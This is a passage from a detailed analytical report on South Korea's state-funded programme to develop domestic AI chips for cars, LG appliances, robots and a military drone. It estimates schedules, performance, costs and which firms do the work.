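A car chip takes two to three years to develop and another one and a half to two and a half years to fit to a vehicle and test for reliability, said Lee Gyu-suk, president of the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, in 함 (2026), in *이규석 현대모비스 사장, “국산 車반도체 2029년 첫 탑재…자생 생태계 키운다”*. He put the total at four to five years. He was describing a separate group of Korean car chips, but Hyundai is the main customer for those too. Counting from September 2026, just after the teams became final, gives these dates:

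| Pace | Ready for production cars |
|---|---|
| Shortest time for both stages | March 2030 |
| Lee's total of four years | September 2030 |
| Lee's total of five years | September 2031 |
| Longest time for both stages | March 2032 |

The project ends in December 2030, so developing the chip has to take less time than the middle of Lee's range. LX Semicon's motor controller took about 40 months from Hyundai's choice of supplier in April 2023 to mass production in August 2026. The driving chip is far more complicated, and its schedule is only a year longer, at 52 months.

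The chip predates the project, so Hyundai probably knows what it wants and may have done some of the early work. The industry source who spoke to 전 expected quick progress for this reason. But accounts of the 2030 goal differ: that source spoke of mass production, while the June report on LX Semicon gave 2030 as the date for finishing development. If that means development of the chip alone, Lee's figures would put it in cars between 2031 and 2033.

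Hyundai's software is unfinished too. On 2 December 2026 the company failed a state-run driving test and had to postpone road trials, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*. Hyundai's chairman, Chung Euisun, said it would take two to two and a half years for self-driving cars to become much more common. HyperAccel will have to settle most of the NPU's design well before then, while 42dot is still changing the software it must run. The first Atria AI cars are due in 2029, so they will need another company's chip, and Hyundai will later have to move working software to the Korean chip.

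In December 2026 Samsung's foundry business proposed moving the chip from 5 to 2 nanometres, according to *삼성 파운드리, 현대차 차량 칩 2나노 생산 논의* (전, 2026). The proposal made the timetable less certain. Samsung has an interest in the move because Tesla is in effect the only customer for the automotive version of its 2-nanometre process, and an industry source told 전 that one customer is not enough to earn back the investment. Hyundai reportedly wants the extra performance for its driver assistance. Another reason for the move is that the design IP for LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory, isn't available for the 5-nanometre process, and a model that reasons in language would benefit greatly from faster memory.

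Samsung began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so a car launched in 2030 would carry a chip from a ten-year-old process. That would be acceptable for a chip that controls a window motor, but it is a handicap for one that runs a premium car's main selling point. Moving to the 2-nanometre process would take extra time, however. 전 lists design changes, the share of working chips per wafer and the maturity of automotive design IP as possible problems, and a source says the 2030 schedule is already tight. HyperAccel's experience would also be less useful, because Samsung's 4-nanometre process is closely related to its 5-nanometre one, while the 2-nanometre process uses a different kind of transistor.

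Hyundai may well gain more from a better chip in 2032 than from an older one in 2030, since it can keep buying from Nvidia in the meantime. The ministry has promised the chip by 2030 and has more to lose from a delay than Hyundai does. Hyundai will have to choose soon, because Gaonchips can't start on the final layout until it knows which process the chip will use.

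## The three appliance chips led by LG Electronics

LG Electronics plans a premium, a midrange and an entry-level SoC because a few dollars of extra cost can rule out an appliance chip. Slow responses are usually acceptable in appliances, whereas a late response from Hyundai's chip could cause a crash. 류 (2026) reports the targets for LG's three chips in *LG전자, AI홈 SoC 풀 라인업 국산화…프리미엄부터 엔트리까지*.

| Chip | Target | Planned products |
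|---|---|---|
| Premium | 30 TOPS or more | Home hubs, service robots, smart mirrors, high-end home security cameras |
| Midrange | 10 TOPS | Products that need several AI functions but can't bear the premium chip's cost and power use |
| Entry | 1.5 TOPS | Refrigerators, washing machines, ovens, wall-mounted control panels, smart switches |

LG's plan became public on 4 August 2026, before the project's teams were final. The chips in the plan match the three appliance chips in the ministry's November roadmap and are almost certainly the same ones.

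### What an appliance can do without a network

Most household tasks need only a small model. The sizes below are typical of published models.

| Task | Kind of model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a wake word | Sound | Under 100,000 |
| Recognise food in a picture | Vision | 3–5 million |
| Spot a cable or a sock on the floor | Vision | 3–10 million |
| Turn free speech into text | Speech | 40–250 million |
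| Hold a conversation or plan a meal | Language | 1–4 billion |

A refrigerator with a camera can take a picture each time the door closes and update its list of contents. A small recognition network needs about 0.6 billion operations per picture, so even the entry chip could finish in a few milliseconds. A robot vacuum cleaner works harder, because it has to look where it is going. If its detection network needs 9 billion operations per picture and handles 15 pictures a second, the load is

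9 billion × 15 = 0.135 trillion operations per second,

or 9% of the entry chip's 1.5 TOPS. The vacuum also has to map the room, but that is largely a job for an ordinary processor.

Other functions need no camera. In 2022 LG exhibited a chip that adjusts motors and compressors so they run efficiently, according to ETNews' *Participating AICAS 2022, unveils their roadmap*. At a Berlin trade fair, LG (2024) showed air conditioners that change the airflow, temperature and humidity when a pet moves around. A small sound model could also recognize a short list of spoken commands, such as "start" or "40 degrees".

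A language model becomes necessary when people can ask for anything in their own words. Someone might ask a home hub what to cook for six guests, one of them vegetarian, with the food already in the refrigerator. The vision model can list the food, but only a language model can make sense of the request and write a reply. LG also wants the premium chip to combine speech, video and sensor readings to infer what people intend and how they feel. Whether it can infer feelings is doubtful, because people who feel the same can look and sound very different, a problem that more TOPS won't solve.

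Memory speed limits how fast a language model writes, but TOPS matter when it reads. The model can process all the words of a request together, so it uses each parameter many times for every trip to memory. A picture can add several hundred tokens to the request. For a model with 3 billion parameters and a request of 1,000 tokens, the work is

2 × 3 billion × 1,000 = 6 trillion operations.

At full speed the premium chip would need 0.2 seconds for this, the midrange chip 0.6 seconds and the entry chip 4 seconds. Real chips rarely get near full speed. At a third of full speed, the entry chip would take 12 seconds to begin its answer, which is longer than most people would wait for a washing machine to respond.

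Some requests need a network connection, however powerful the chip is. At the Berlin fair, LG's hub also helped to call a taxi, which can't be done offline.

### A few dollars and a few watts

LG already has its own appliance chip, the DQ-C, which handles AI control, voice recognition and the display. It is a 28-nanometre chip, according to Evertiq's *LG Electronics expands home appliance AI chip range*, so it is made with an old, cheap process. LG fitted more than a million appliances with DQ-C chips in 2025 and expects the number to reach several million in 2026, as 이 (2026) reports in *LG전자, 가전용 칩 '100만개' 돌파…반도체로 가전 영토 넓힌다*. More than 100 models now use the chip.

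At 3 million appliances a year, $5 of extra parts in each would cost LG $15 million a year. A language model raises the cost of parts even if the chip is cheap, because the 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.5 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, while the vision models above fit in a few megabytes.

Development costs, however, favour fewer designs made in larger volumes. If a chip costs 30 billion won to develop and goes into 3 million products, development adds 10,000 won (about $6.50) to each. With 300,000 products, it adds 100,000 won. The entry chip should reach millions of washing machines and refrigerators fairly easily. The premium chip is for hubs, mirrors and robots, which sell in much smaller numbers, so it will be the hardest of the three to justify without a subsidy.

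Power use matters even for an appliance that plugs into the wall. A refrigerator that uses 350 kilowatt-hours a year draws 40 watts on average. A chip drawing 5 watts around the clock would add 44 kilowatt-hours, or an eighth, and could push the refrigerator into a lower efficiency class. Designers can avoid most of this increase by letting the chip sleep until the door opens. A home hub can't sleep as deeply because it has to listen for a wake word all day. It typically keeps a tiny circuit on to detect the word and starts the large NPU only afterwards.

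류 gives no power limits for LG's three chips. As a rough guide, Mobilint's REGULUS, an existing Korean product, delivers the midrange target of 10 TOPS at about 3 watts. That is acceptable for a vacuum cleaner in motion but high for a wall switch.

LG has been too optimistic about appliance chips before. ETNews reported that it planned to put its own AI chip in all its household appliances from the second half of 2022. Four years later, the DQ-C is in 100-odd models. LG hasn't explained why the rollout has been slow, but the most likely reason is cost, since a basic washing machine runs well on a much simpler controller.

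### What the state is paying for

The ministry's June 2026 call offered 90.1 billion won in support over 54 months, 18.8 billion of it in 2026, according to 김. It combined three sub-projects in one programme. In this format a single lead organisation, here LG, normally coordinates all the sub-projects so that the chips and software work together. The ministry had already chosen a group in Gwangju for an earlier appliance-chip programme, as Park reported in *Gwangju City Leads the Development of Domestic AI Semiconductors*.

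If the 90.1 billion won is all state money, the appliance chips account for three of the project's ten outputs and get 18% of the state's contribution. That is about 30 billion won per chip, compared with an average of 51 billion per output. The lower figure is reasonable because appliance chips don't need the safety engineering of a car chip, and at least the entry chip doesn't need an expensive process.

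The ministry set aside more for the second half of 2026 than for an average full year afterwards. The remaining 71.3 billion won covers four years, or about 17.8 billion won a year. Funding may be higher at the start because chip designers have large early bills for design IP and software licences.

LG could probably have designed all three chips itself. Its chip design centre dates back to 1992 and has about 500 employees, according to Asia Economy's *Expansion of On-Device AI Chip 'DQ-C' for Home Appliances*. In June 2026, LG began offering to design chips for other companies on TSMC's processes, as 전 (2026) reports in *LG전자, TSMC 공정 기반 디자인 서비스 본격화*. In the project, however, LG sets the requirements based on its experience with the DQ-C, and Korean fabless companies develop new chips to meet them. As with Hyundai, the subsidy probably serves mainly to bring smaller Korean firms into the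 project.

LG also has alternatives if their chips disappoint. LG said it has discussed working with Tenstorrent, a North American company that licenses processor and NPU designs, on chips for appliances and smart homes. According to Asia Economy's *After Developing On-Device AI Chip 'DQ-C'*, LG was also planning to reduce production costs by building its next appliance AI chip from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that share a package. It isn't clear whether that chip has become part of the project or will compete with it.

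### Who designs which chip

The reports on the winners are not fully consistent. On 31 August 2026, 전 wrote that Mobilint had won one LG appliance task and HyperAccel the other. The same day, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that the design house CoAsia SEMI would develop two AI SoCs in LG's home-AI programme. The ministry, however, counts three chips and three sub-projects.

Mobilint leads chip development in three robot projects but is only a joint research partner in LG's home programme, according to a later company announcement reported in *모빌린트, LG·두산·대동과 '온디바이스 AI 칩' 공동 개발* (전, 2026). Mobilint is therefore probably supplying an NPU, or helping with one, for an SoC that another company puts together. HyperAccel has that role in Hyundai's car chip, where LX Semicon is responsible for the SoC.

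CoAsia SEMI could plausibly put the SoCs together. In 2022 its parent, CoAsia, announced a 5-nanometre driver-assistance chip built around an American company's NPU, as Park reported in *KoAsia Collaborates with US AI SoC Company*. Samsung will very probably manufacture CoAsia SEMI's two chips, because CoAsia SEMI is one of Samsung's design-house partners.

Two arrangements would fit these reports:

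- HyperAccel is responsible for the premium chip, and CoAsia SEMI develops the midrange and entry chips with Mobilint's NPU technology. This accounts for all three chips. The third sub-project could then be the common software that LG is developing with start-ups.
- CoAsia SEMI develops the premium chip around HyperAccel's NPU and the midrange chip around Mobilint's. Somebody else, perhaps working directly from the DQ-C, develops the entry chip.

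The first possibility is simpler, but HyperAccel would have to design a complete SoC, including camera and sound circuits, which it has never sold, and would still need a design house. In both cases, HyperAccel works on the premium chip and Mobilint on the midrange one. This division suits the companies because HyperAccel's processors are made for language models and Mobilint's REGULUS already meets the midrange target. The division of work is still an inference, and who designs the entry chip is the least certain part.

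The common software is essential because the chips use NPUs from two companies. Each NPU has its own instructions, so engineers have to convert and test an AI model separately for each one. LG wants the same AI models and services to work on all its chips and appliances. Otherwise, engineers adding a voice function to 100 appliance models could have to do much of the work three times.

### The chip that is coming a year early

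장 reports that manufacture of one appliance chip is due to start at least a year earlier than originally planned, but doesn't say which chip or why. The ministry announced the change along with priority for the project's prototypes at Samsung's foundry and easier payment terms for design IP. Both measures would save time, but they also apply to the other chips, so they can't explain why this one moved ahead.

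The entry chip is the best candidate. LG has used the DQ-C in similar appliances since 2023 and knows what the new chip has to do. Its 1.5 TOPS NPU is small, and its older manufacturing process makes unexpected problems less likely and corrections cheaper. The midrange chip is also possible, if Mobilint can adapt much of REGULUS. The premium chip is unlikely, because it combines the largest NPU with the fastest memory connection and the least settled software.

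It is also unclear whether the ministry uses "manufacture" to mean prototypes or mass production. If it means prototypes, the chip could arrive in 2027, since the project's general target for prototypes is 2028. That would be fast for a team formed in August 2026, but feasible for a chip derived from an existing one. If it means mass production for a 2030 appliance, the new date would be 2029 or earlier. Either way, an early entry chip would let LG test the team's work in ordinary washing machines before relying on the same companies for a talking home hub.

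### Would a Korean chip end the dependence?

The ministry is funding appliance chips because Samsung, LG, Google and Amazon are racing to control the smart home. It wants a Korean chipset and platform so that the country can escape technological dependence, 김 reports. The platform matters because a chip would do little by itself.

A family that tells Google's assistant to start an LG washing machine is using Google's platform, whoever designed the chip in the machine. Google handles the request and learns about the family's habits. If LG instead ran its own smart-home platform, ThinQ, on a Qualcomm chip, it would depend on Qualcomm for parts but keep its customers.

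In September 2026, a month after the teams became final, LG unveiled a voice agent for its home hub that people can interrupt mid-sentence. LG developed the technology with Microsoft, according to 류 (2026) in *LG전자-MS, '사람처럼 대화하는' 씽큐온 만든다…끼어들기도 척척*. The agent almost certainly runs on Microsoft's servers. Home hubs are one of the main products planned for the premium chip, so LG is coming to rely on a foreign service for the job the chip is supposed to do.

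The premium chip could still reduce LG's dependence on Microsoft. LG's own family of language models, EXAONE, includes one with 1.2 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, these take up 0.6 gigabytes, and memory that delivers 60 gigabytes a second would allow up to 100 tokens a second, far faster than speech. Such a model could control the heating or suggest a recipe without Microsoft, although it would do worse on difficult questions. LG would also avoid paying for server time whenever someone talked to a hub it had sold years earlier. That saving may be a stronger reason to use the chip than national independence.

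The benefit to the rest of the industry depends on who else may buy the chips. Samsung has its own platform and chip designers, and has little reason to adopt parts specified by its closest rival. Smaller makers of switches and control panels could use the entry chip, but if its software works best with ThinQ, they would mostly be replacing their dependence on Google with dependence on LG.

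## The robot and drone chips

The other four of the project's eight chips are for LG Electronics' humanoid, Doosan Robotics' collaborative arm, Daedong's unmanned farm machine and KAI's drone. The companies haven't announced performance targets for these chips, so the times and power supplies below are estimates based on how such machines usually work.

| Machine | What it has to notice | Time to react | Power supply |
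|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Its own balance, objects, people, speech | About 5 ms for balance, up to half a second for a decision | Battery |
| Collaborative arm | Parts to pick up, people nearby | A few ms after contact, about 100 ms for someone approaching | Mains |
| Farm machine | Crop rows, ditches, people hidden by plants | About 300 ms | Engine or large battery |
| Drone | Its own position, obstacles, targets | A few ms to stay level, under 100 ms to avoid an obstacle | Battery or engine |

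### Fast reflexes and slow decisions

A standing humanoid is an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to tip, its lean grows about 2.7-fold in a time that depends on the height of its centre of mass, h, and on gravity, g:

√(h ÷ g) = √(0.9 m ÷ 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 0.3 seconds.

If a robot leans by 1 centimetre, the uncorrected lean grows to 1.4 centimetres after a tenth of a second and about 27 centimetres after a full second, when the robot probably can't recover. A large AI model can easily take a third of a second just to process an image of a table and select which plate to pick up.

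Engineers therefore split control into two layers. In the slow layer, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a request such as "clear the table" and produces a short series of target positions a few times a second. In the fast layer, a much smaller program reads the joint angles and balance sensors hundreds of times a second and corrects the joints. Each motor also has its own controller, which adjusts the current thousands of times a second.

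A Chinese humanoid robot unveiled in September 2026 has a similar structure. Its AI computing and motion control are separate but linked, according to Global Times' *World's first embodied AI robot with fully domestic electronic architecture unveiled* (2026). *China Deploys First Humanoid Robot Built on Fully Domestic Electronic Architecture* (2026) reports that LimX Dynamics supplied the body and the software that connects high-level decisions to the motors, and the networking company Kyland supplied the electronics in between.

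The slow layer needs a lot of arithmetic and even more memory speed. Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters reads 800 tokens of pictures and instructions, then writes 10 tokens that describe a movement. Reading takes

2 × 3 billion × 800 = 4.8 trillion operations.

The pass that reads the input also produces the first output token. For each of the other nine, the chip must read all 1.5 gigabytes of parameters from memory again, which adds up to 13.5 gigabytes of memory traffic. Mobilint now advertises its ARIES chip at 160 TOPS. At a third of that speed, ARIES would read the input in 0.09 seconds, and with its 66 GB/s memory it would need another 0.20 seconds to write the answer. It could therefore make about three decisions a second, spending two-thirds of the time on memory traffic.

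The fast layer needs very little computing power. A network with 2 million parameters that runs 200 times a second performs 0.8 billion operations a second, less than a thousandth of 1 TOPS, and it fits in on-chip memory. But it has to finish within 5 milliseconds every time. If it had to wait 0.3 seconds for the large model, a 1-centimetre lean would grow to 2.7 centimetres before the robot reacted. The designer can prevent this by reserving part of the NPU for the fast layer or by running it on a separate processor.

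### LG's humanoid

LG's humanoid is for homes and other everyday spaces, where it is supposed to tidy up, carry things, serve and use tools. It has to run several AI models at once to understand scenes, choose actions, recognise objects, walk, and process speech and sensor data, as 전 (2026) explains in *모빌린트, '휴머노이드 온디바이스 AI 플랫폼' 국책과제 수행*. LG and Mobilint plan to test whether running the models together delays control. They will also measure power use and heat on battery, and check whether the electronics survive long operation, vibration and knocks.

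The battery limits how much power the chip can use. A humanoid with a 1-kilowatt-hour battery and motors that draw 300 watts on average could work for 3 hours and 20 minutes if its computer used no power. A 25-watt chip shortens that by 15 minutes, and a 100-watt computer shortens it by 50 minutes. The robot also has little room for a heat sink or a fan.

Mobilint is developing an accelerator for this robot, mounted on a small module, and software to convert AI models to run on the accelerator. An accelerator is easier to design than a full SoC, but LG will still need a main processor. If LG buys one abroad, its humanoid would combine a Korean NPU with a foreign main chip.

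### Teaching a robot human movements

NC AI, an offshoot of the Korean games company NCSoft, is to turn human movements into training data for LG's robot. NC AI and LG are in the same consortium, according to *NC AI, 휴머노이드 AI 기술개발 사업 참여* (곽, 2026). Game studios have long recorded actors to animate characters, and NC AI's chief executive, Lee Yeon-soo, cites the company's experience in motion control. The work is much harder for a robot because, unlike a game character, it can't ignore gravity.

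Suppose a robot with a 50-centimetre arm copies an actor with a 70-centimetre arm reaching for a cup. If the robot matches the actor's joint angles, its hand stops 20 centimetres short. If it instead puts its hand where the actor's was, it may have to lean so far that it falls over.

Software for "retargeting" looks for a compromise. A common method is to choose, for each moment of the recording, the robot's joint angles q that make this sum as small as possible:

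Σ wᵢ × |pᵢ(q) − s × hᵢ|².

Here hᵢ is the position of a point on the actor's body, such as a hand or a knee, and pᵢ(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot. The factor s corrects for body size, and the weight wᵢ is larger for points that matter more to the task, such as the hand when the robot reaches for a cup. The software rejects any answer that bends a joint too far, makes a foot slide or leaves the robot off balance. NC AI's system will account for joint limits, body proportions, foot support and balance, according to Financial News' *NC AI Selected for MOTIE National Project to Develop Domestic Autonomous Humanoids* (2026).

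The result is still only a recording, and a robot that replayed it would fall at the first unexpected push. The next step is general motion tracking, in which a network learns to follow many different movements while staying upright. It practises in simulation, where it is rewarded for staying close to the recorded movement and penalised for falling. A server simulating 4,000 robots at real-time speed gathers more than five months of practice in an hour. Engineers typically vary the floor's friction, the load's weight and the motors' strength so that the network doesn't depend on one exact set of simulated conditions.

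NC AI will produce the initial training data for this step in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings. It also plans to add a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change, so that the robot can carry out long, multi-step tasks. If the world model runs on the robot, it will leave less memory for the other large models.

This training can take place on ordinary servers, and the robot's chip only has to run the finished network. But the simulation has to include the chip's delay between sensing and moving, because a robot whose network was trained with a 5-millisecond delay may wobble if the actual delay is 20 milliseconds. The project's prototypes aren't due until 2028, so NC AI will have to assume a delay and may have to retrain the network later.

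Choi Hong-seop, head of the Korean company Maum AI, says that putting the same AI model on different robots doesn't make them move the same way. He says in 진 (2026), *"휴머노이드 경쟁, 정부가 첫 고객 돼야...머리·몸 동시 개발이 핵심"*, that Chinese companies develop the body, the model and the data together. LG's consortium has the same aim but divides the work among several companies, so a change to the robot's hips, for example, could mean new work for NC AI and new tests for Mobilint.

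### Doosan's arm and Daedong's farm machine

A collaborative robot arm works without a safety fence. Sensors in the joints detect a collision, and an ordinary safety controller stops the arm without using the NPU. The NPU is more useful for recognising the parts to pick up and for detecting people before the arm touches them.

The NPU's delay affects how close people can come while the arm is working. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second and takes 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to brake. A person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume. If the chip needs 0.1 seconds to notice the person, the arm has to start reacting when they are

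0.1 m + 0.1 m + (1.6 × 0.3) m = 0.68 m

apart. If it needs 0.4 seconds, the distance grows to 1.46 metres, and the arm would keep stopping for colleagues who were only walking past. Factories normally use certified laser scanners for this job, because a neural network is much harder to certify, so a fast NPU won't remove the scanner soon.

Doosan's arm probably has the weakest need for a new chip. It can run on wall power, and a cable to a server in the same building adds very little delay. The need is greater if Doosan mounts the arm on a battery-powered cart that moves around the factory. Mobilint is to supply a chip and a software kit and test how well they work with Doosan's robot platform.

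Daedong has a much better reason to run AI on the machine, because many fields have a poor mobile signal. Its machines also have more time to react than a car does. At 8 km/h, a farm machine travels 67 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, and with moderate braking it stops about 80 centimetres later. Recognising what is in front of the machine is harder, because of dust, low sun and mud on the lens. The camera may see only the hat of a person crouching in a rice field. Daedong would probably gain more from a larger, more accurate vision model than from a faster one.

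A tractor's engine can easily supply 25 watts for a chip, but removing the heat is harder. Dust and rain make a fan unreliable, so the chip has to lose its heat through a sealed case, even on hot August afternoons. Farm tests also depend on the season, so if prototypes arrive in late 2028, Daedong will have only two harvests to test them before the project ends.

### How Mobilint won four tasks

Mobilint won four tasks, the most of any company. Three are for robots, and the fourth is part of LG's appliance work. Other firms competed for the work, but all three robot makers preferred Mobilint, an industry source told 전 without explaining why.

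One likely reason is that Mobilint already sells chips in two useful sizes. REGULUS, the 3-watt SoC, is for robots, drones and other small devices. Mobilint sells the much larger ARIES on a 25-watt card, the MLA100, according to 전 (2026), in *모빌린트, 자체 NPU 기반 에지·온프레미스 AI 추론시장 공략 가속*. The MLA400 server card has four ARIES chips and is rated at 640 TOPS. A server with six MLA100 cards has 96 gigabytes of memory, or 16 per chip, which is plenty for the 3-billion-parameter model. Doosan or LG could start testing software on these products long before the new chips exist.

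The 160 TOPS figure for ARIES needs some caution because the chip was rated at 80 TOPS when SEMIFIVE (2024) announced its mass production. The hardware has probably not doubled in speed since then. The new figure may count 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones, which can often double a rating.

Software is another likely reason. 모빌린트 (2024), the company's own profile, reported that Mobilint's tools could handle over 200 AI models. The figure is now more than 490, according to the World Economic Forum's *MOBILINT*. A robot maker can try many models on the chip without waiting for Mobilint's engineers to convert each one.

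Shin Dong-ju founded Mobilint in April 2019, a year after finishing a doctorate on low-power AI processors. The company grew from 44 employees in 2024 to between 120 and 130 by August 2026, according to *The Next Battleground After AI Semiconductors Is On-Premises* (Kim, 2026). In spring 2026 it raised 70 billion won ($46.4 million) from investors including Praxis Capital Partners and the investment unit of the steel group POSCO (Wowtale, *Mobilint Raises $46.4M Series C, Bets Big on Edge AI*, 2026). Another POSCO company, POSCO DX, is to build Mobilint's NPU into its industrial control system, which should give Mobilint useful experience for its work on Doosan's robot arm.

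Shin told Kim that Mobilint mainly sells servers, which customers install on their own premises, and robots are still a side business. One order is for equipment to analyse video from about 4,000 motorway cameras. He considers devices a harder market than data centres because an accelerator is big but structurally simple, while an SoC for a robot combines dozens of kinds of design IP. Mobilint has made one such SoC, REGULUS, but a chip that could run a robot's large models would be far more complex.

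### The SEMIFIVE contract

On 1 October 2026 the Korean design house SEMIFIVE announced a contract to develop a robot chip for Mobilint under the project. SEMIFIVE had already worked with Mobilint on ARIES, which Samsung manufactures, but this time it takes over much earlier in the process. Mobilint sets the performance targets and specifications, and SEMIFIVE handles everything from detailed design to packaging, testing and mass production, according to Design & Reuse's *SEMIFIVE Signs Turnkey Contract with Mobilint to Develop Robotics AI Chip*. Mobilint has so few engineers that it could hardly develop several robot chips without such help.

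The announcement gives farm robots as an example of where the chip will go, so the contract almost certainly covers Daedong's machine. It may cover Doosan's arm or LG's humanoid as well. SEMIFIVE didn't announce the price, the manufacturing process or the schedule, but its other work offers some clues:

- **Process:** The chip will use LPDDR6 memory, which rules out Samsung's 5-nanometre process for now. If Samsung makes the chip, it will probably use its 4- or 2-nanometre process.
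- **Price:** In March 2026 SEMIFIVE signed a contract worth about 18 billion won ($12.5 million) to develop a 4-nanometre NPU for an unnamed company, Digital Today reported. A 2-nanometre chip would cost considerably more.
- **Schedule:** Kim (2026), in *SemiFive Inc. Signs Contract to Design and Supply AI NPU Semiconductor ASICs*, describes an 18.2 billion won contract that runs from November 2025 to the end of 2027, possibly the same one. An equally long contract for Mobilint would end around November 2028.

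That date would fit the project's target of prototypes in 2028, with little time to spare.

The chip will also have PCIe Gen6, a fast link to other electronics, and UCIe-S, a connection between chiplets. These are surprising choices for a farm robot. Four PCIe Gen6 lanes carry about 30 gigabytes a second in each direction, while the eight cameras in the earlier car example produce 2.9 gigabytes a second. The links make more sense if Mobilint also wants to use the design in servers or combine several chiplets for bigger jobs. Reuse would help pay for the chip, though Daedong may get expensive features it doesn't need.

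### One NPU for three robots

Collaborative arms, humanoids and unmanned farm machines sell in small numbers compared with washing machines, so a separate chip design for each would be hard to pay for. Mobilint can develop one NPU and one set of software tools, then change the number of NPU cores, the memory and the connections for each robot. A software fix for Doosan could also help Daedong. With chiplets, Mobilint could put the same piece of silicon in all three and use two or more where a robot needs more computing power.

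But a shared design also means shared mistakes. Suppose each chip has a 30% chance of failing. If three companies designed the chips independently, the chance that all three would fail would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If failure would come from a fault in an NPU shared by all three chips, the chance that they all fail is 30%. The expected number of successful chips is 2.1 whether or not they share a design, but with a shared design the ministry is much more likely to end up with either three or none.

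Mobilint's size adds to the risk. Its 125 employees, divided among four tasks, come to about 31 per task at most, and fewer if some work on servers. The company would also run out of money fairly quickly without state funding. If each employee costs 120 million won a year, the payroll is 15 billion won, and a single contract like SEMIFIVE's March order would cost more than that. Late state funding or a slump in server sales could therefore delay three robots and part of LG's appliance work at the same time.

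Sharing the NPU is still sensible, because three separate start-ups would each have had less money and fewer customers. The ministry can limit the damage by having Mobilint test the NPU in one robot before the other two designs are final. Meanwhile, the buyers can keep their software easy to move to another company's chip.

### The drone chip

KAI's partners for the defence chip are Gaonchips, the design house that also works on Hyundai's car chip, and SuperGate, a smaller Korean company. 전 doesn't say how the two companies divide the work. Gaonchips presumably handles the layout and production, which would leave most of the chip's design to SuperGate.

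A drone needs the same two layers of control as a humanoid. A small flight controller keeps it level, adjusting the motors hundreds of times a second, while the AI chip recognises obstacles and works out a route. A drone flying at 100 km/h has about one second to detect a cable 30 metres ahead, choose a way round and turn. If an enemy jams its satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position by tracking features on the ground with its cameras.

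For a small drone, the weight of the computer can matter more than its electricity use. The power needed to hover rises with mass to the power of 1.5. Take a 2-kilogram drone that uses 250 watts to hover, and add 100 grams of circuit board and heat sink:

250 W × (2.1 ÷ 2)^1.5 ≈ 269 W.

Carrying the extra weight takes 19 watts, nearly twice as much as a 10-watt chip uses. Saving a few watts in the chip therefore also reduces the power needed to fly, because the heat sink can be lighter. On a large aircraft with an engine, neither saving matters much.

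Military electronics commonly have to work from −55 to 125 °C, a wider range than the car grade in the earlier example, and withstand hard shocks and vibration. Thin air at high altitude also carries away less heat. Chips in the satellites that are reportedly part of the same effort would also be exposed to radiation, which can flip bits in memory. The project's design block for extreme environments could help with some of these conditions.

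An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can take the chip apart. The chip should therefore keep the AI model encrypted, refuse software without a valid digital signature, and erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Designing and manufacturing the chip in South Korea would make it easier to check for hidden functions and could reduce the need for foreign export licences. But the chip could still contain foreign design IP, which would need the same checks.

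The ministry's 2025 plan was for drones that could decide on strikes without a communication link, so nobody could call off a mistaken attack. If the recognition software were right 99% of the time and 1 in 100 vehicles below the drone were military, half of the vehicles it marked as targets would be civilian. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would mark 99 of the 100 military ones and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. A faster chip could run a more accurate model or check more pictures before the drone decides, but it could not substitute for a person who could stop the attack.

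Small production runs make the chip expensive. If KAI used it in 1,000 drones, the whole effort's 95.3 billion won would come to 95 million won (about $62,000) per drone, and with 10,000 drones it would still be about $6,200 each. That is tolerable for a large military aircraft but far too much for a cheap single-use drone. The armed forces may accept the cost for a secure domestic supply, but SuperGate would struggle to build a business on the chip unless it could also sell it for civilian drones.

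## How the chips are to be designed, manufactured and tested

The ministry wants prototypes by 2028 and all ten outputs by 2030. This section follows Daedong's farm-robot chip through the stages as an example, because most of its team is known. Daedong sets the requirements, Mobilint provides the NPU, and the design house SEMIFIVE does most of the remaining work. The dates below assume a start in September 2026 and are based on typical durations for this kind of chip, not the team's own schedule.

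| Stage | Who does it | Usual time | Likely dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Daedong, Mobilint | 2–4 months | To November 2026 |
| Architecture | Mobilint, SEMIFIVE | 3–6 months | To April 2027 |
| Licensing design IP | Mobilint, SEMIFIVE, IP suppliers | 2–6 months | To mid-2027 |
| Detailed design and verification | SEMIFIVE, Mobilint | 10–15 months | To March 2028 |
| Layout | SEMIFIVE | 6–9 months, partly alongside verification | To June 2028 |
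| Release to the foundry | SEMIFIVE | 2–4 weeks | July 2028 |
| Prototype | Foundry, probably Samsung | 4–6 months | December 2028 |
| Laboratory testing | Mobilint, SEMIFIVE | 3–6 months | To April 2029 |
| Module and software | Mobilint | 6–12 months, partly before the prototype | To mid-2029 |
| Corrected chip, if necessary | SEMIFIVE, foundry | 6–9 months | To the end of 2029 |
| Trial in farm machines | Daedong | At least one season | 2029 and 2030 |
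| Start of mass production | Foundry, SEMIFIVE | 3–6 months | Late 2030 |

On these dates, the prototypes only just meet the 2028 target. Chip development usually takes two to three years, according to *"개발기간 9개월로 단축"… 삼성 파운드리, 2나노·DTCO로 AI칩 승부수* (전, 2026). That would mean the prototypes arrive between September 2028 and September 2029.

Samsung says one customer cut development time to nine months for a 2-nanometre car chip. 전 presumes that the customer is Tesla, which had already designed driving chips. Tools that transfer an existing design to a new process accounted for part of the reduction, and the nine months apparently end when the design goes to the foundry. A team that is still writing its specification can't expect a similar timeline.

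The roadmap's goal is to develop and verify the ten outputs by 2030, 장 reports. A chip could therefore meet the target without entering mass production.

### From specification to verification

In the specification, Daedong has to quantify its machine's requirements, such as how many cameras it has, which AI models it runs and how hot it gets. These requirements often change later. Going from four cameras to eight can be settled in one meeting in 2026, but in 2028 it could require a new memory connection and months of repeated layout. Because Daedong leads the task, its partners may find it hard to refuse late changes.

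Mobilint and SEMIFIVE then choose the number of NPU cores, the amount of on-chip memory and the speed of the link to external memory. They check these choices by running AI models on a simulated chip. The main danger is that a chip suited to the models of 2027 will run poorly with those of 2030, when Daedong could first sell it.

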